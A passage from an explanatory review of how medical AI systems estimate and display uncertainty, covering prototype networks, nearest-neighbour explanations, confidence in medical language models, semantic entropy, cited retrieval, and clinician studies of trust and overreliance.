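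Suppose the program finds five neighbours at each of three layers, and five of the 15 are melanomas and ten are naevi. Ten neighbours then have a label other than "melanoma", and five have a label other than "naevus". The method uses conformal prediction to assess whether these counts are unusually high. For each calibration case, it counts the neighbours whose label differs from the true diagnosis. If 4% of these cases have ten or more such neighbours, the support for "melanoma" is 0.04. If 30% have five or more, the support for "naevus" is 0.30. The method would answer "naevus", although the classifier answered "melanoma". The low support even for "naevus" would show the doctor that the neighbours were unusually divided.

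According to Jiang and colleagues, Papernot and McDaniel showed that this improves calibration and makes a network more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are small changes made to an input to cause a wrong prediction. But the program must store and search every training case at every layer. Early layers also often respond to colour and texture, so the neighbours found there may be photographs taken with the same camera as the man's that don't show the same disease.

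### Far from everything

The trust score is a ratio of distances, and Papernot and McDaniel's method counts the labels of neighboring cases, so neither shows when a lesion is far from every stored case. In the example below, the distances are invented and the classifier predicts melanoma for all three lesions.

| Lesion | Nearest melanoma | Nearest other diagnosis | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
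| The man's spot | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| A typical melanoma | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| A rare tumour missing from the collection | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |

The rare tumour gets a reassuring score although no case in the collection resembles it. Softmax probabilities can also fail to flag it, because they can be close to 1 even for inputs far from any training case.

The remedy is to set a limit on the distance itself. A developer takes, say, 1,000 ordinary lesions from outside the stored collection and measures how far each one lies from its tenth-nearest stored case, whatever that case's diagnosis. If 990 of the distances are below 9, the limit can be 9. The man's spot might be at a distance of 5 from its tenth-nearest case, which would be within the limit. The rare tumour would exceed it, and the screen could warn the doctor that the collection contains nothing like this tumour.

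The limit is set so that about 1% of ordinary lesions will also exceed it. If two lesions in 1,000 are of a kind missing from the collection, even a program that flagged both would also flag about ten ordinary ones. A warning is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is wrong, but it is a reason to examine the lesion without the model's help.

The method also depends on what the embedding represents. A network trained only on pigmented lesions could place a pale melanoma close to a harmless growth, and the distance would then look normal. A new camera could cause the opposite failure, pushing every photograph past the limit while most of the predictions stayed correct. No distance limit will catch a melanoma that looks just like the moles in the collection.

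### Diagnosis by weighted resemblance

In a prototype network, the comparison with stored examples produces the diagnosis. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built one for breast masses on mammograms, adapting a design called ProtoPNet that had worked well for identifying birds. Their model first classifies the edge of the mass as circumscribed (clearly outlined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with spikes radiating from it, a sign of cancer). It works as follows:

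1. A neural network divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and represents each of the 196 cells by 512 numbers.
2. The model measures how similar each cell is to each of 11 prototypes. Every prototype is a cell from a training image with a known type of edge.
3. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest similarities.
4. It multiplies these averages by learned weights and adds them up, which gives one score for each type of edge.
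5. Softmax turns the three scores into probabilities.

If *d* is the squared distance between a cell and a prototype,

similarity = log((*d* + 1) / (*d* + ε)),

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the result finite when *d* is zero. A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of about 2.4, a distance of 1 gives 0.7 and a distance of 9 gives 0.1, so only close matches count for much.

A simplified model with one prototype for each type of edge illustrates the weighted sum. A mass has similarities of 2.4 to the spiculated prototype, 0.7 to the indistinct one and 0.1 to the circumscribed one. Each prototype has a weight of +1 for its own type and −1 for the others, as at the start of training. The spiculated score is 2.4 − 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.6, and the other two are −1.8 and −3.0. Softmax gives "spiculated" a probability of 96%.

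A second formula calculates the probability of cancer from the three unnormalised edge scores alone, with weights of +6 for spiculated, −10 for indistinct and −16 for circumscribed. A radiologist can trace a high probability back to a spiculated edge, and from there to the training images with similar spikes. On a small test set of 75 images, the model separated malignant from benign masses with an AUC of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.94). An ordinary network that could use the whole image reached 0.87, and radiologists with more information about the patients reached 0.91. Barnett and colleagues note that doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer, so a change from 95% to 5% would not alter the decision. They hope that showing the model's reasons will be more useful, but they did not test the model with radiologists.

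### Half the evidence outside the lesion

When Barnett and colleagues first applied the bird-identification design to mammograms, it classified lesion edges with an AUC of 0.91. Of the 5% of pixels that best matched the prototypes, however, only 51% lay within the lesion. The rest were in surrounding tissue, which can carry information about the patient's age or the equipment.

To correct this, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the edge on 30 images. During training, the developers penalised matches outside the marked part on those images and outside the lesion on the others. The share within the lesion rose to 94% and the AUC rose to 0.95, although another design change also contributed to the AUC gain. The share on the part of the edge that the radiologist had marked rose from 24% to only 41%.

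This episode supports prototype networks in one respect, because the display showed the developers which tissue the model was using and they could act on it. They could also delete unsuitable prototypes, and removing four of the original 15 lowered the AUC by just 0.004.

### Eight readers and a hundred EEGs

A prototype can also be a whole recording. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, applied the approach to electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity. Their model sorts 50-second samples from intensive-care patients into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other". It learned from 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients.

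*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same study, describes 45 prototypes. Each of the six categories has five, and each of the 15 possible pairs of categories has one, because many recordings fall between two patterns. The model multiplies the similarity to each prototype by a learned weight and adds the results, so the closest prototype does not always contribute most to the score. In one example from the interface, the nearest prototype had a similarity of 0.911 and a weight of 0.430, which added 0.392 to the score of the predicted pattern. The third-nearest had a similarity of 0.760 and a weight of 0.548, which added 0.417.

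To test whether the model helped people, the developers invited 13 participants, of whom eight finished. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, but no EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the AI and once without, in an order assigned at random. With the AI, participants saw the patient's EEG beside one prototype, along with a bar chart of the model's probabilities.

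Mean accuracy rose from 47% to 71%. Every reader improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. In the survey afterwards, all seven respondents said they would recommend the system to people learning to identify the patterns.

The gain is large, but the study can't show that the prototypes caused it. No group saw the probabilities without a prototype, and non-experts who copied the top bar of a good model would also have improved. Agreement between pairs of readers rose from 47% to 62%, which is equally consistent with copying and with better judgement. One reader said the AI "seemed to struggle the most with coming up with comparable eeg". The published results also don't separate the samples the AI got right from those it got wrong, so they don't show whether the prototypes reduced or increased overreliance.

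The choice of samples probably also made the system look better than it would in practice. The developers picked EEGs on which experts largely agreed and included equal numbers from each category. An intensive-care unit has many ambiguous recordings, and doctors need the most help with those. When the developers tested the model alone on data from a second hospital, its average AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.91 at the first.

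### Faithful to which calculation?

Patrício and colleagues attribute the growing interest in models of this kind to the drawbacks of explaining a model after it has been trained. Barnett and colleagues claim "perfect fidelity" for the EEG model, meaning that the explanation follows the same steps as the prediction. This is true of the last steps, because the similarities and weights on the screen are the numbers the model adds up. The same is not true of a heat map or of neighbours attached to an ordinary classifier.

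However, the full interface shows only three of the 45 prototypes at a time, and readers in the study saw one. The prototypes not shown also affect the result, and many of them lower the predicted pattern's score. An exact explanation would need all 45 terms, which few doctors would have time to read.

The similarity is harder to inspect. A deep network produces the numbers being compared, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician still has to guess how much weight features such as amplitude carry. In an image model, a highlighted cell can also mislead because its 512 numbers usually depend on pixels well outside the cell. Two cells may match because both mammograms came from the same machine. The reported match would be accurate, but a radiologist might then see a resemblance between the edges that played no part in it.

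*This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the matches make sense to doctors. Tang and colleagues studied brief spikes in the EEG that indicate epilepsy. Eight experts had labelled each one-second sample, and they disagreed on 81% of the samples. The researchers trained a prototype network, then replaced its prototypes with all 12,411 training samples. The resulting model, ProtoEEG-kNN, finds the ten most similar samples and averages the experts' votes on them. If 60% of those votes were for a spike, the model outputs 0.6, so both its answer and its confidence come from the stored cases.

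Four neurologists and one trainee then looked at 100 EEGs with clear spikes. For each EEG, they ranked four possible matches by similarity without knowing where the matches came from.

| Source of the match | Ranked most similar | Accuracy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47.4% | 81.2% |
| An earlier nearest-neighbour network | 37.0% | 77.2% |
| Prototype network | 5.2% | 80.2% |
| Random EEG with the same label | 10.4% | |

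The prototype network was almost as accurate as the best model, and its prototypes determined its predictions, but the experts preferred a random EEG with the same label to its matches. This may be because a small set of prototypes can't cover spikes that vary so much in shape and location. Training may add to the problem, since it pulls every sample towards a prototype with the same label even if the two look different. Such a match would show a doctor how the model reached its answer but would be a poor example to compare with her patient's recording.

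Using every training sample solved much of this problem and brought the output closer to the experts' votes. The predictions explained 53% of the variation in those votes, compared with 21% for the prototype network. Tang and colleagues have not yet tested the model on patients from elsewhere. Their experts judged only resemblance, so the effect on diagnosis is unknown.

Their other experiments show why accuracy and AUC are poor guides to the quality of matches. They had built clinical knowledge into the similarity measure, including the range of each signal and which electrodes mattered most. When they removed all of it, accuracy stayed at 81.1% and the AUC rose slightly, from 0.876 to 0.885. But in the example they show, the matches looked much less like the patient's EEG.

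## Confidence and retrieved cases in medical language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses, but a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes its answer in free text. Some of these models can read images. If the doctor uploads the photograph of the man's back and asks for a diagnosis, the reply might be "melanoma", "malignant melanoma" or "this is most likely a melanoma". *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) points out that the possible answers include every string of words, so a program can't check them all to calculate a probability for each diagnosis. Developers instead estimate uncertainty from the probabilities of the words in the answer, a confidence level the model writes down, or the agreement among repeated answers.

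### The probability of the next word

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, which reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the diagnosis. If the model has four equally likely replies and all of them mean melanoma, each reply has a probability of only 0.25, even though the total probability of melanoma is 1.

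Multiple-choice exams avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. It compared the probability of the chosen letter with the confidence, from 0 to 100, that each model stated when asked. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine, the letter's probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the stated confidence. For Phi-3-Mini, the least accurate, the AUCs were 0.71 and 0.51.

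Records of real patients gave much worse results. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, turned the vital signs and blood results of 660 hospital patients into sentences and asked two open models whether each patient had sepsis, an irregular heartbeat or heart failure. The mean AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing, for the probability of the "yes" token and 0.51 for the percentages the models stated. The token probabilities all lay between 0.323 and 0.337. For sepsis, which 43% of the patients had, one model's nearly constant token probability still had an ECE of 7%, against 9% for a conventional classifier trained on the same records.

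Gao and colleagues explain that these models learn which words tend to follow others, which is different from learning how common a disease is among similar patients. A classifier trained on the models' embeddings did nearly as well for sepsis as the one trained on the raw records, so the models did contain some of the relevant information. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better.

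### Confidence in words and numbers

A model generates a stated confidence, such as "90%" or "high", as text, like the rest of its answer. Doctors can read it directly, without access to token probabilities, which some companies do not release. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy. In the licensing-exam study, ratings were typically between 90 and 100, and wrong answers also received ratings in this range.

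Newer models are better calibrated. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 exam questions from 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECE of 6.0% and GPT-5 had 6.3%, while GPT-4o had 12.7%. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but had an ECE of 9.4% because it was overconfident. Averaged over the models, the ECE was 4.1% for skin questions and 14.1% for social and preventive medicine. The study did not report discrimination, so its results don't show whether the stated confidence would flag errors.

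Estimating confidence is harder for questions about images. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every model it tested, across three families, was overconfident, and that larger models were no less so.

Further training can help models recognise uncertainty. In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), models labelled their confidence as low, medium or high on 50 diagnostic cases, with five attempts at each. A model trained in a single stage gave wrong answers with high confidence in 17.4% of all attempts, compared with 3.1% for a model trained in several stages. The multi-stage model's high-confidence answers were right 82.2% of the time, which implies that it used the label for only about one answer in six. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could recognise diagnostic uncertainty in hospital records. The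 best unmodified model scored 5.7%, while fine-tuned models scored 59% to 66%.

### Training with a black image

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two small models to state better-calibrated confidence when answering multiple-choice questions about medical images. They proceeded as follows:

1. Take 4,000 questions and make three altered versions of each: one with a black image, one with shuffled options and new wrong answers, and one with both changes.
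2. Have the model answer each version ten times and record the share of correct answers.
3. Train the model to state a confidence close to that share, so seven right answers out of ten give a target of 0.7.
4. Train it so that when a change to the question lowers its accuracy, its confidence falls by the same amount.

Two more training terms keep the confidence from becoming extreme and the answers from drifting. The black image matters because these models write fluently about pictures that show nothing. When asked which cancer a black image contained, MedGemma described a "solid, homogenous mass" and diagnosed a kidney tumour. Without step 4, the trained model's AUC on familiar questions fell from 0.926 to 0.736.

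The table shows MedGemma's results before and after training.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (source of the training questions) | 70.5% → 80.5% | 14.6% → 18.4% | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 44.5% → 9.7% | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedXpertQA (hardest) | 23.8% → 23.4% | 65.6% → 18.4% | 0.486 → 0.514 |

Senoglu and colleagues report that their method cut calibration error by at least 60%. This is true of the average over the three sets, but MedGemma's calibration error rose on the familiar questions. It answered 80.5% of them correctly with a mean confidence of about 0.64 (0.72 for right answers and 0.32 for wrong ones), so it had become underconfident. Its scores were still far more useful than before, because they separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

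They also calculated what a clinician would see if the system showed only answers with a confidence of at least 6 out of 10. For every 100 familiar cases, the trained MedGemma would show 71 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and would withhold about 9 right answers. The other model, Qwen2-VL, would also show 3 wrong answers but would withhold about 21 right ones.

On the hardest questions, the threshold reduced MedGemma's wrong answers from 76 per 100 cases to 25 by withholding low-confidence answers. But the confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.514), so about three-quarters of the answers that passed the threshold would still be wrong. A doctor would have more reason to believe them because the system had withheld the rest. No clinicians took part, and Senoglu and colleagues expect confidence in free-text answers to be much harder to calibrate.

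### Ten answers, seven melanomas

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then calculates the entropy of the groups. For the man with the spot, the ten answers might be these.

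| Meaning | Wordings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | "melanoma", "malignant melanoma", "likely a melanoma" and four others | 0.7 |
| Naevus | "benign naevus", "ordinary mole" | 0.2 |
| Benign keratosis | "benign keratosis" | 0.1 |

*H* = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits

Without the grouping, ten different wordings would give 3.32 bits, the highest possible value, although seven of them agree. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives a real example, in which one configuration of Mistral Large answered a question about a patient with heart disease 500 times. The wordings had an entropy of 1.145 bits, but all fell into one clinical category, so the entropy of the categories was zero.

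The result depends on how strictly the program groups answers. "Superficial spreading melanoma" implies "melanoma", but the reverse is not true, so the two-way rule would separate them, even though they are the same answer for a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy.

Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and general tasks and found a mean AUC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy calculated from the token probabilities alone. Testoni and Calixto calculated semantic entropy by grouping answers by the option chosen, and found it the best method overall on 1,810 medical questions. The smallest of their ten models had the highest AUC but was among the worst calibrated.

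*Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) uses semantic entropy to flag uncertain diagnoses for additional review. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*. They asked GPT-4o 706 questions about radiology images, 15 times each, and withheld the answer if the entropy was too high. With their stricter limit, 0.3 in base-10 logarithms, the system answered 334 questions and accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%. The man's entropy is 0.35 on that scale, so the system would not have answered. The procedure took about six seconds and cost about $0.72 per question.

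Most of that gain came from the change in the mix of questions. Of the 334 that remained, 294 asked about the type of scan, its plane or the organ it showed, and GPT-4o answered 74% of such questions correctly without any filter. The filter did help with diagnosis, but the system answered only 40 of the full test's 331 questions about abnormalities and diagnoses, leaving nearly nine in ten unanswered. It got 18 of the 40 right (45%), compared with 26% without the filter.

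Semantic entropy misses any mistake that the model repeats consistently, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. A deep ensemble has the same weakness when its networks share an error. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers and found that even the best models it tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident on problems they often got wrong.

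### Past cases in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents to read along with the question, and these can include reports of similar patients. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built such a system for dermatology, called CORA:

1. The developers cut guidelines, a textbook and 7,936 published case reports into passages and store an embedding of each.
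2. For a new question, the program retrieves the 50 passages with the closest embeddings.
3. A language model judges whether these passages are sufficient. If they are not, it rewrites the search and tries again, up to three rounds in all.
4. A ranking program selects the ten most relevant passages, and the system places them before the question with a number for each.
5. Another language model answers from these passages and lists the numbers of the ones it used.

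Chanda and colleagues tested whether retrieval from the case reports helped models answer questions based on newer reports, published after the models' training ended. With retrieval, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5%, and the weaker Gemma 3's rose from 37.5% to 60.2%. These figures cover only the 437 of 998 questions for which step 3 found sufficient material, so they measure the benefit of retrieval when the collection contains relevant material.

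CORA's passages are part of the model's input, so they can change the answer, unlike the neighbours displayed beside an ordinary classifier. But a citation doesn't prove that a particular passage changed the answer, because the list in step 5 is also generated text and the model might have given the same answer without the passage it cites. Deleting the passage and asking again would test this.

The doctor can inspect only what the screen shows, which might be two cited passages out of the ten the model received. Each is an extract and may omit the photograph she would need to judge whether the earlier patient resembles hers.

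Suppose the model answers "melanoma" for the man and cites a report of a 60-year-old whose dark, uneven spot proved to be a melanoma. The report shows that a melanoma can look like this, but not how often such spots are melanomas. A search for moles that look the same would probably find a report too. The cited case favours melanoma only if it shares a feature with the man's lesion that moles rarely have. The model can therefore cite a real case accurately and still give the wrong diagnosis.

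### Forty-six physicians and a cited answer

Chanda and colleagues then tested how cited passages affect physicians. The 46 participants, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with up to five cited passages, rated whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. The invitation did not tell them that some of CORA's answers were wrong. The passages came from guidelines and a textbook, so the experiment did not test the effect of showing past cases. Another dermatology experiment from 2026 compared language-model explanations with similar images.

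Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. Rearranging the published counts gives the physicians' accuracy separately for the cases CORA answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly.

| Correct answers by physicians | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) | All 736 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing CORA's answer | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (70.8%) |
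| After seeing it | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (82.6%) |

Physicians' accuracy rose by 16 points when CORA was right and fell by 18 when it was wrong. If physicians kept responding the same way, the overall benefit would disappear once CORA's accuracy fell from 87.5% to about 53%.

Overreliance, which Chanda and colleagues call false reliance, occurred mostly when a citation seemed convincing. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA, but not both, was initially right.

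| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to give weight to citations. On questions with three raters, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. In the disagreements covered by the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where a citation appeared to support its answer. Following CORA was usually the better choice, which makes the cases where it was wrong hard to catch. A passage can be about the right disease and drug but lack the fact needed to answer the question.

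The experiment doesn't prove that the citations caused the overreliance. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have been more likely to call a passage supportive. The 35% figure is based on 23 decisions (95% confidence interval 17% to 53%). No group of physicians saw the answer without citations or simply reconsidered their own first answers, so the source of the gain in accuracy is also uncertain.

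Chanda and colleagues don't describe an on-screen confidence score, so their study doesn't show whether one would have warned physicians about the wrong answers that seemed well supported.

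## What clinicians do when shown a model's uncertainty

An uncertainty estimate can protect a patient only if someone acts on it. Suppose the man's spot is a melanoma and the classifier calls it a naevus, with a score of 0.55. Developers hope for this chain of events:

1. The wrong answer gets a lower score than right answers usually do.
2. The doctor sees the score and doubts the answer.
3. She examines the lesion again.
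4. She rejects "naevus".
5. She settles on the right diagnosis or orders a biopsy.

Developers can check the first step without clinicians by measuring discrimination. The other four steps depend on the doctor, and an experiment that measures only her trust or reading time covers one of them. A high score can also do harm, because a doctor shown the wrong answer with a score of 0.95 might look less carefully than if she had seen no score.

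### Forms of display

The same doubt can reach the doctor in several forms.

| Form | What the screen might show for the man | What the doctor can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | melanoma 55%, naevus 30%, benign keratosis 10%, basal cell carcinoma 5% | where the doubt comes from |
| Category | "some evidence of melanoma" | whether the score was 0.55 or 0.69 |
| Interval | melanoma, 35% to 75% | which values in the range are more likely |
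| Map over the image | colour on the parts of the lesion's edge that the model outlined with least certainty | whether the diagnosis is in doubt |
| List of features | most of the doubt comes from one item in his record | whether more information would help |

Uncertainty can also be shown as a prediction set. Fan suggests coloured overlays for radiology and confidence intervals for risks calculated from health records. He adds that a surgeon may want to know whether a region is uncertain because the scan is flawed or because the model was trained on too few similar patients.

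### Twenty-eight readers of breast ultrasound

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested percentages and maps on 28 health professionals in the United States, about 60% of them radiologists. The participants classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant in five stages of ten images each, always in the same order:

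1. no AI
2. the AI's diagnosis alone
3. the diagnosis with a probability for each of the three options
4. the same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image
5. the same, with areas of high and low confidence marked separately

From the second stage on, participants rated their trust in each AI suggestion and their agreement with it on a five-point scale. Those who disagreed gave their own diagnosis. The AI's suggestions were correct about 80% of the time.

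The analysis counted a top probability of 90% or more as high and anything lower as low. It compared both with the second stage, which showed no probabilities. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| Change compared with no score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | −0.163 (p = 0.023) | +0.103 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement | −0.186 (p = 0.005) | +0.108 (p = 0.121) |
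| Time per diagnosis | +0.131 (p = 0.009) | −0.012 (p = 0.818) |
| Accuracy | −0.087 (p = 0.675) | −0.015 (p = 0.020) |

When scores were low, participants trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer, as hoped. Time increased by 0.131 from an average of 0.260 without a score, or by about half, though the paper gives no unit. Rezaeian and colleagues compare this with a study of pilots by McGuirl and Sarter, in which continually updated confidence information made pilots less likely to follow a system blindly. But the extra caution did not make the diagnoses more accurate.

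High scores increased trust and agreement only slightly, and neither increase was statistically significant, although the abstract states that high scores "substantially increased trust" and led to overreliance. The evidence for overreliance is the fall in accuracy, but that row of the table probably contains an error. A p-value depends on how large an effect is relative to its margin of error. In the first three rows, the margins for low and high scores are nearly equal, but the p-values in the accuracy row would require one margin to be about 30 times the other. If the two accuracy figures were swapped, the margins would match again. High scores would then have lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points instead of 1.5, which would make the paper's main finding considerably stronger.

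Even a fall of 8.7 points would not prove overreliance. Participants were right 73.8% of the time when they saw the diagnosis alone, so someone who copied every answer from an AI with 80% accuracy would have done better. Copying could have lowered accuracy only if the high-scoring answers were wrong unusually often, or if people copied mostly the wrong ones. Rezaeian and colleagues do not report how often the AI was right at high and at low scores, so their results don't show whether it was right more often when its scores were higher. Accuracy could also have fallen because the images that got high scores were harder for people than those in the second stage, or because participants always saw them later in the session, when they may have been tired.

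### "Strong evidence" and "some evidence"

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) presented the model's uncertainty in categories instead of percentages. The study recruited 120 clinicians specialising in dermatology, of whom 116 finished. Each clinician diagnosed the same set of lesions three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation.

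The AI looked for features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two that are typical of melanoma. The explanation named the features and outlined them. The screen showed "strong evidence" of a feature if its calibrated score was above 0.7, and "some evidence" otherwise. The researchers counted the AI as certain if it had strong evidence of at least one feature, which it had in 71% of the readings.

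Clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnosis from 1 to 10. In the third round, which showed the AI's certainty, their average was 7.82 when the AI was certain and 7.69 when it was not (p = 0.039). In the second round, which did not show certainty, their averages for the same lesions were 7.54 and 7.47, so part of the third-round gap probably reflects how easy the lesions were to diagnose. Subtracting the second-round gap leaves an effect of about 0.06 points for the display, and the paper does not test whether that differs from zero. Trust in the AI's diagnosis was 6.95 when the AI was certain and 6.96 when it was uncertain.

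So the second step of the chain largely failed here. The wording may be one reason, since "some evidence of melanoma" can sound like support for the diagnosis. The label also described individual features, so a diagnosis of melanoma could rest on one strong feature and one weak one, and the researchers would still count the AI as certain. They took the 0.7 cut-off from earlier work on uncalibrated scores and acknowledge that theirs were calibrated, so it may not separate right from wrong answers in their study.

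With the full explanation in the third round, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18% compared with the second round. Accuracy hardly changed (72.3% and 73.2%). Clinicians agreed with 63.0% of the AI's wrong predictions in the second round and 67.9% in the third. That increase was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points), but the results give no sign that the explanation helped clinicians catch the AI's errors. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't separate the effect of the confidence labels from that of the named features and outlines.

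### A quicker look at the spine

Uncertainty maps seem better suited to a model that outlines a lesion, because the outline can be right in one place and wrong in another. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, trained a network to outline infected tissue on MRI scans. Surgeons need this outline to plan how much tissue to remove. The program used Monte Carlo dropout to calculate an entropy for every pixel and displayed the results as a heat map.

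In the kind of case the physicians later saw, the model made more errors when its uncertainty was higher. On 50 scans from two other hospitals, it misclassified 2.1% of pixels in the third of cases with the lowest uncertainty, 8.7% in the middle third and 18.4% in the highest third. An uncertainty cut-off chosen in advance identified 84.3% of the unreliable outlines.

Nine physicians then reviewed 30 of these cases, ten each with good, medium and poor outlines. Each physician saw 15 cases with the map and 15 without, which made 270 evaluations.

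| Average | Outline alone | Outline with map |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Rated quality of the outline (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Review time | 45.2 seconds | 38.6 seconds |

Duan and colleagues present these results as a clinical benefit and write that the maps let physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. They did not measure this, since the physicians did not mark errors or redraw outlines. A useful map should raise trust in good outlines and lower it in poor ones, but the published results do not report trust in the two groups separately. A third of the cases had poor outlines, so a rise in average trust could mean that physicians relied more on outlines they should have rejected.

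The quality ratings add to this concern, because physicians rated outlines higher when they saw the map, even though it does not alter the outline. They also spent 15% less time on each case on average, although the hoped-for benefit depends on their looking again at doubtful cases. They may have saved time on easy cases and given more attention to hard ones, but an overall average can't show this.

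The paper also reports an "alert accuracy" of 80% in obvious failures, meaning that the map highlighted the region the model got wrong in four of five cases. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The figure also doesn't show whether any physician noticed the highlighted region.

### When 227 radiologists saw the AI's probabilities

The largest experiment comes from economics. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists estimated the probability that a patient had each possible finding, such as fluid around the lungs. The experiment varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, counts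 314,400 recorded probabilities for 324 patient cases.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, though the clinical history did. The radiologists' answers moved towards the AI's probabilities, so they had not ignored it. Their accuracy improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The AI also made unsure radiologists more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

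This is nearly the reverse of what the breast study concluded. It also contradicts the hoped-for chain, in which a probability near the middle should prompt radiologists to rely on their own judgement. They may instead have averaged the AI's probability with their own. A radiologist who is rightly 90% sure of a finding and moves halfway towards the AI's 50% ends up at 70%, although the 50% may mean only that the AI did not detect what she saw.

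Agarwal and colleagues explain the results by two errors in radiologists' reasoning. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own information, which alone would make the AI less useful than it could be, but never harmful. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, and this error can do harm.

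An invented example shows the effect. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds of a finding are even. A hazy patch makes the radiologist 70% sure of it. The AI responds to the same patch and also gives 70%. It has added no new evidence, so she should stay at 70%. If she treats it as a second, independent opinion, she multiplies the odds:

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, or a probability of about 84%.

She is now too sure, and if the patch is misleading, the AI has made her error worse. Calibration doesn't prevent this, because both 70% figures can be perfectly calibrated.

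The experiment has limits as a test of uncertainty displays. It compared AI probabilities with no AI, and no group saw the AI's answer without a probability, so the results don't show what the probability itself added. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these findings have no definitive test. In one of the three designs, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities only on a second reading of the same 50 cases, although the researchers found no sign that the order affected accuracy.

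### Which feature is in doubt?

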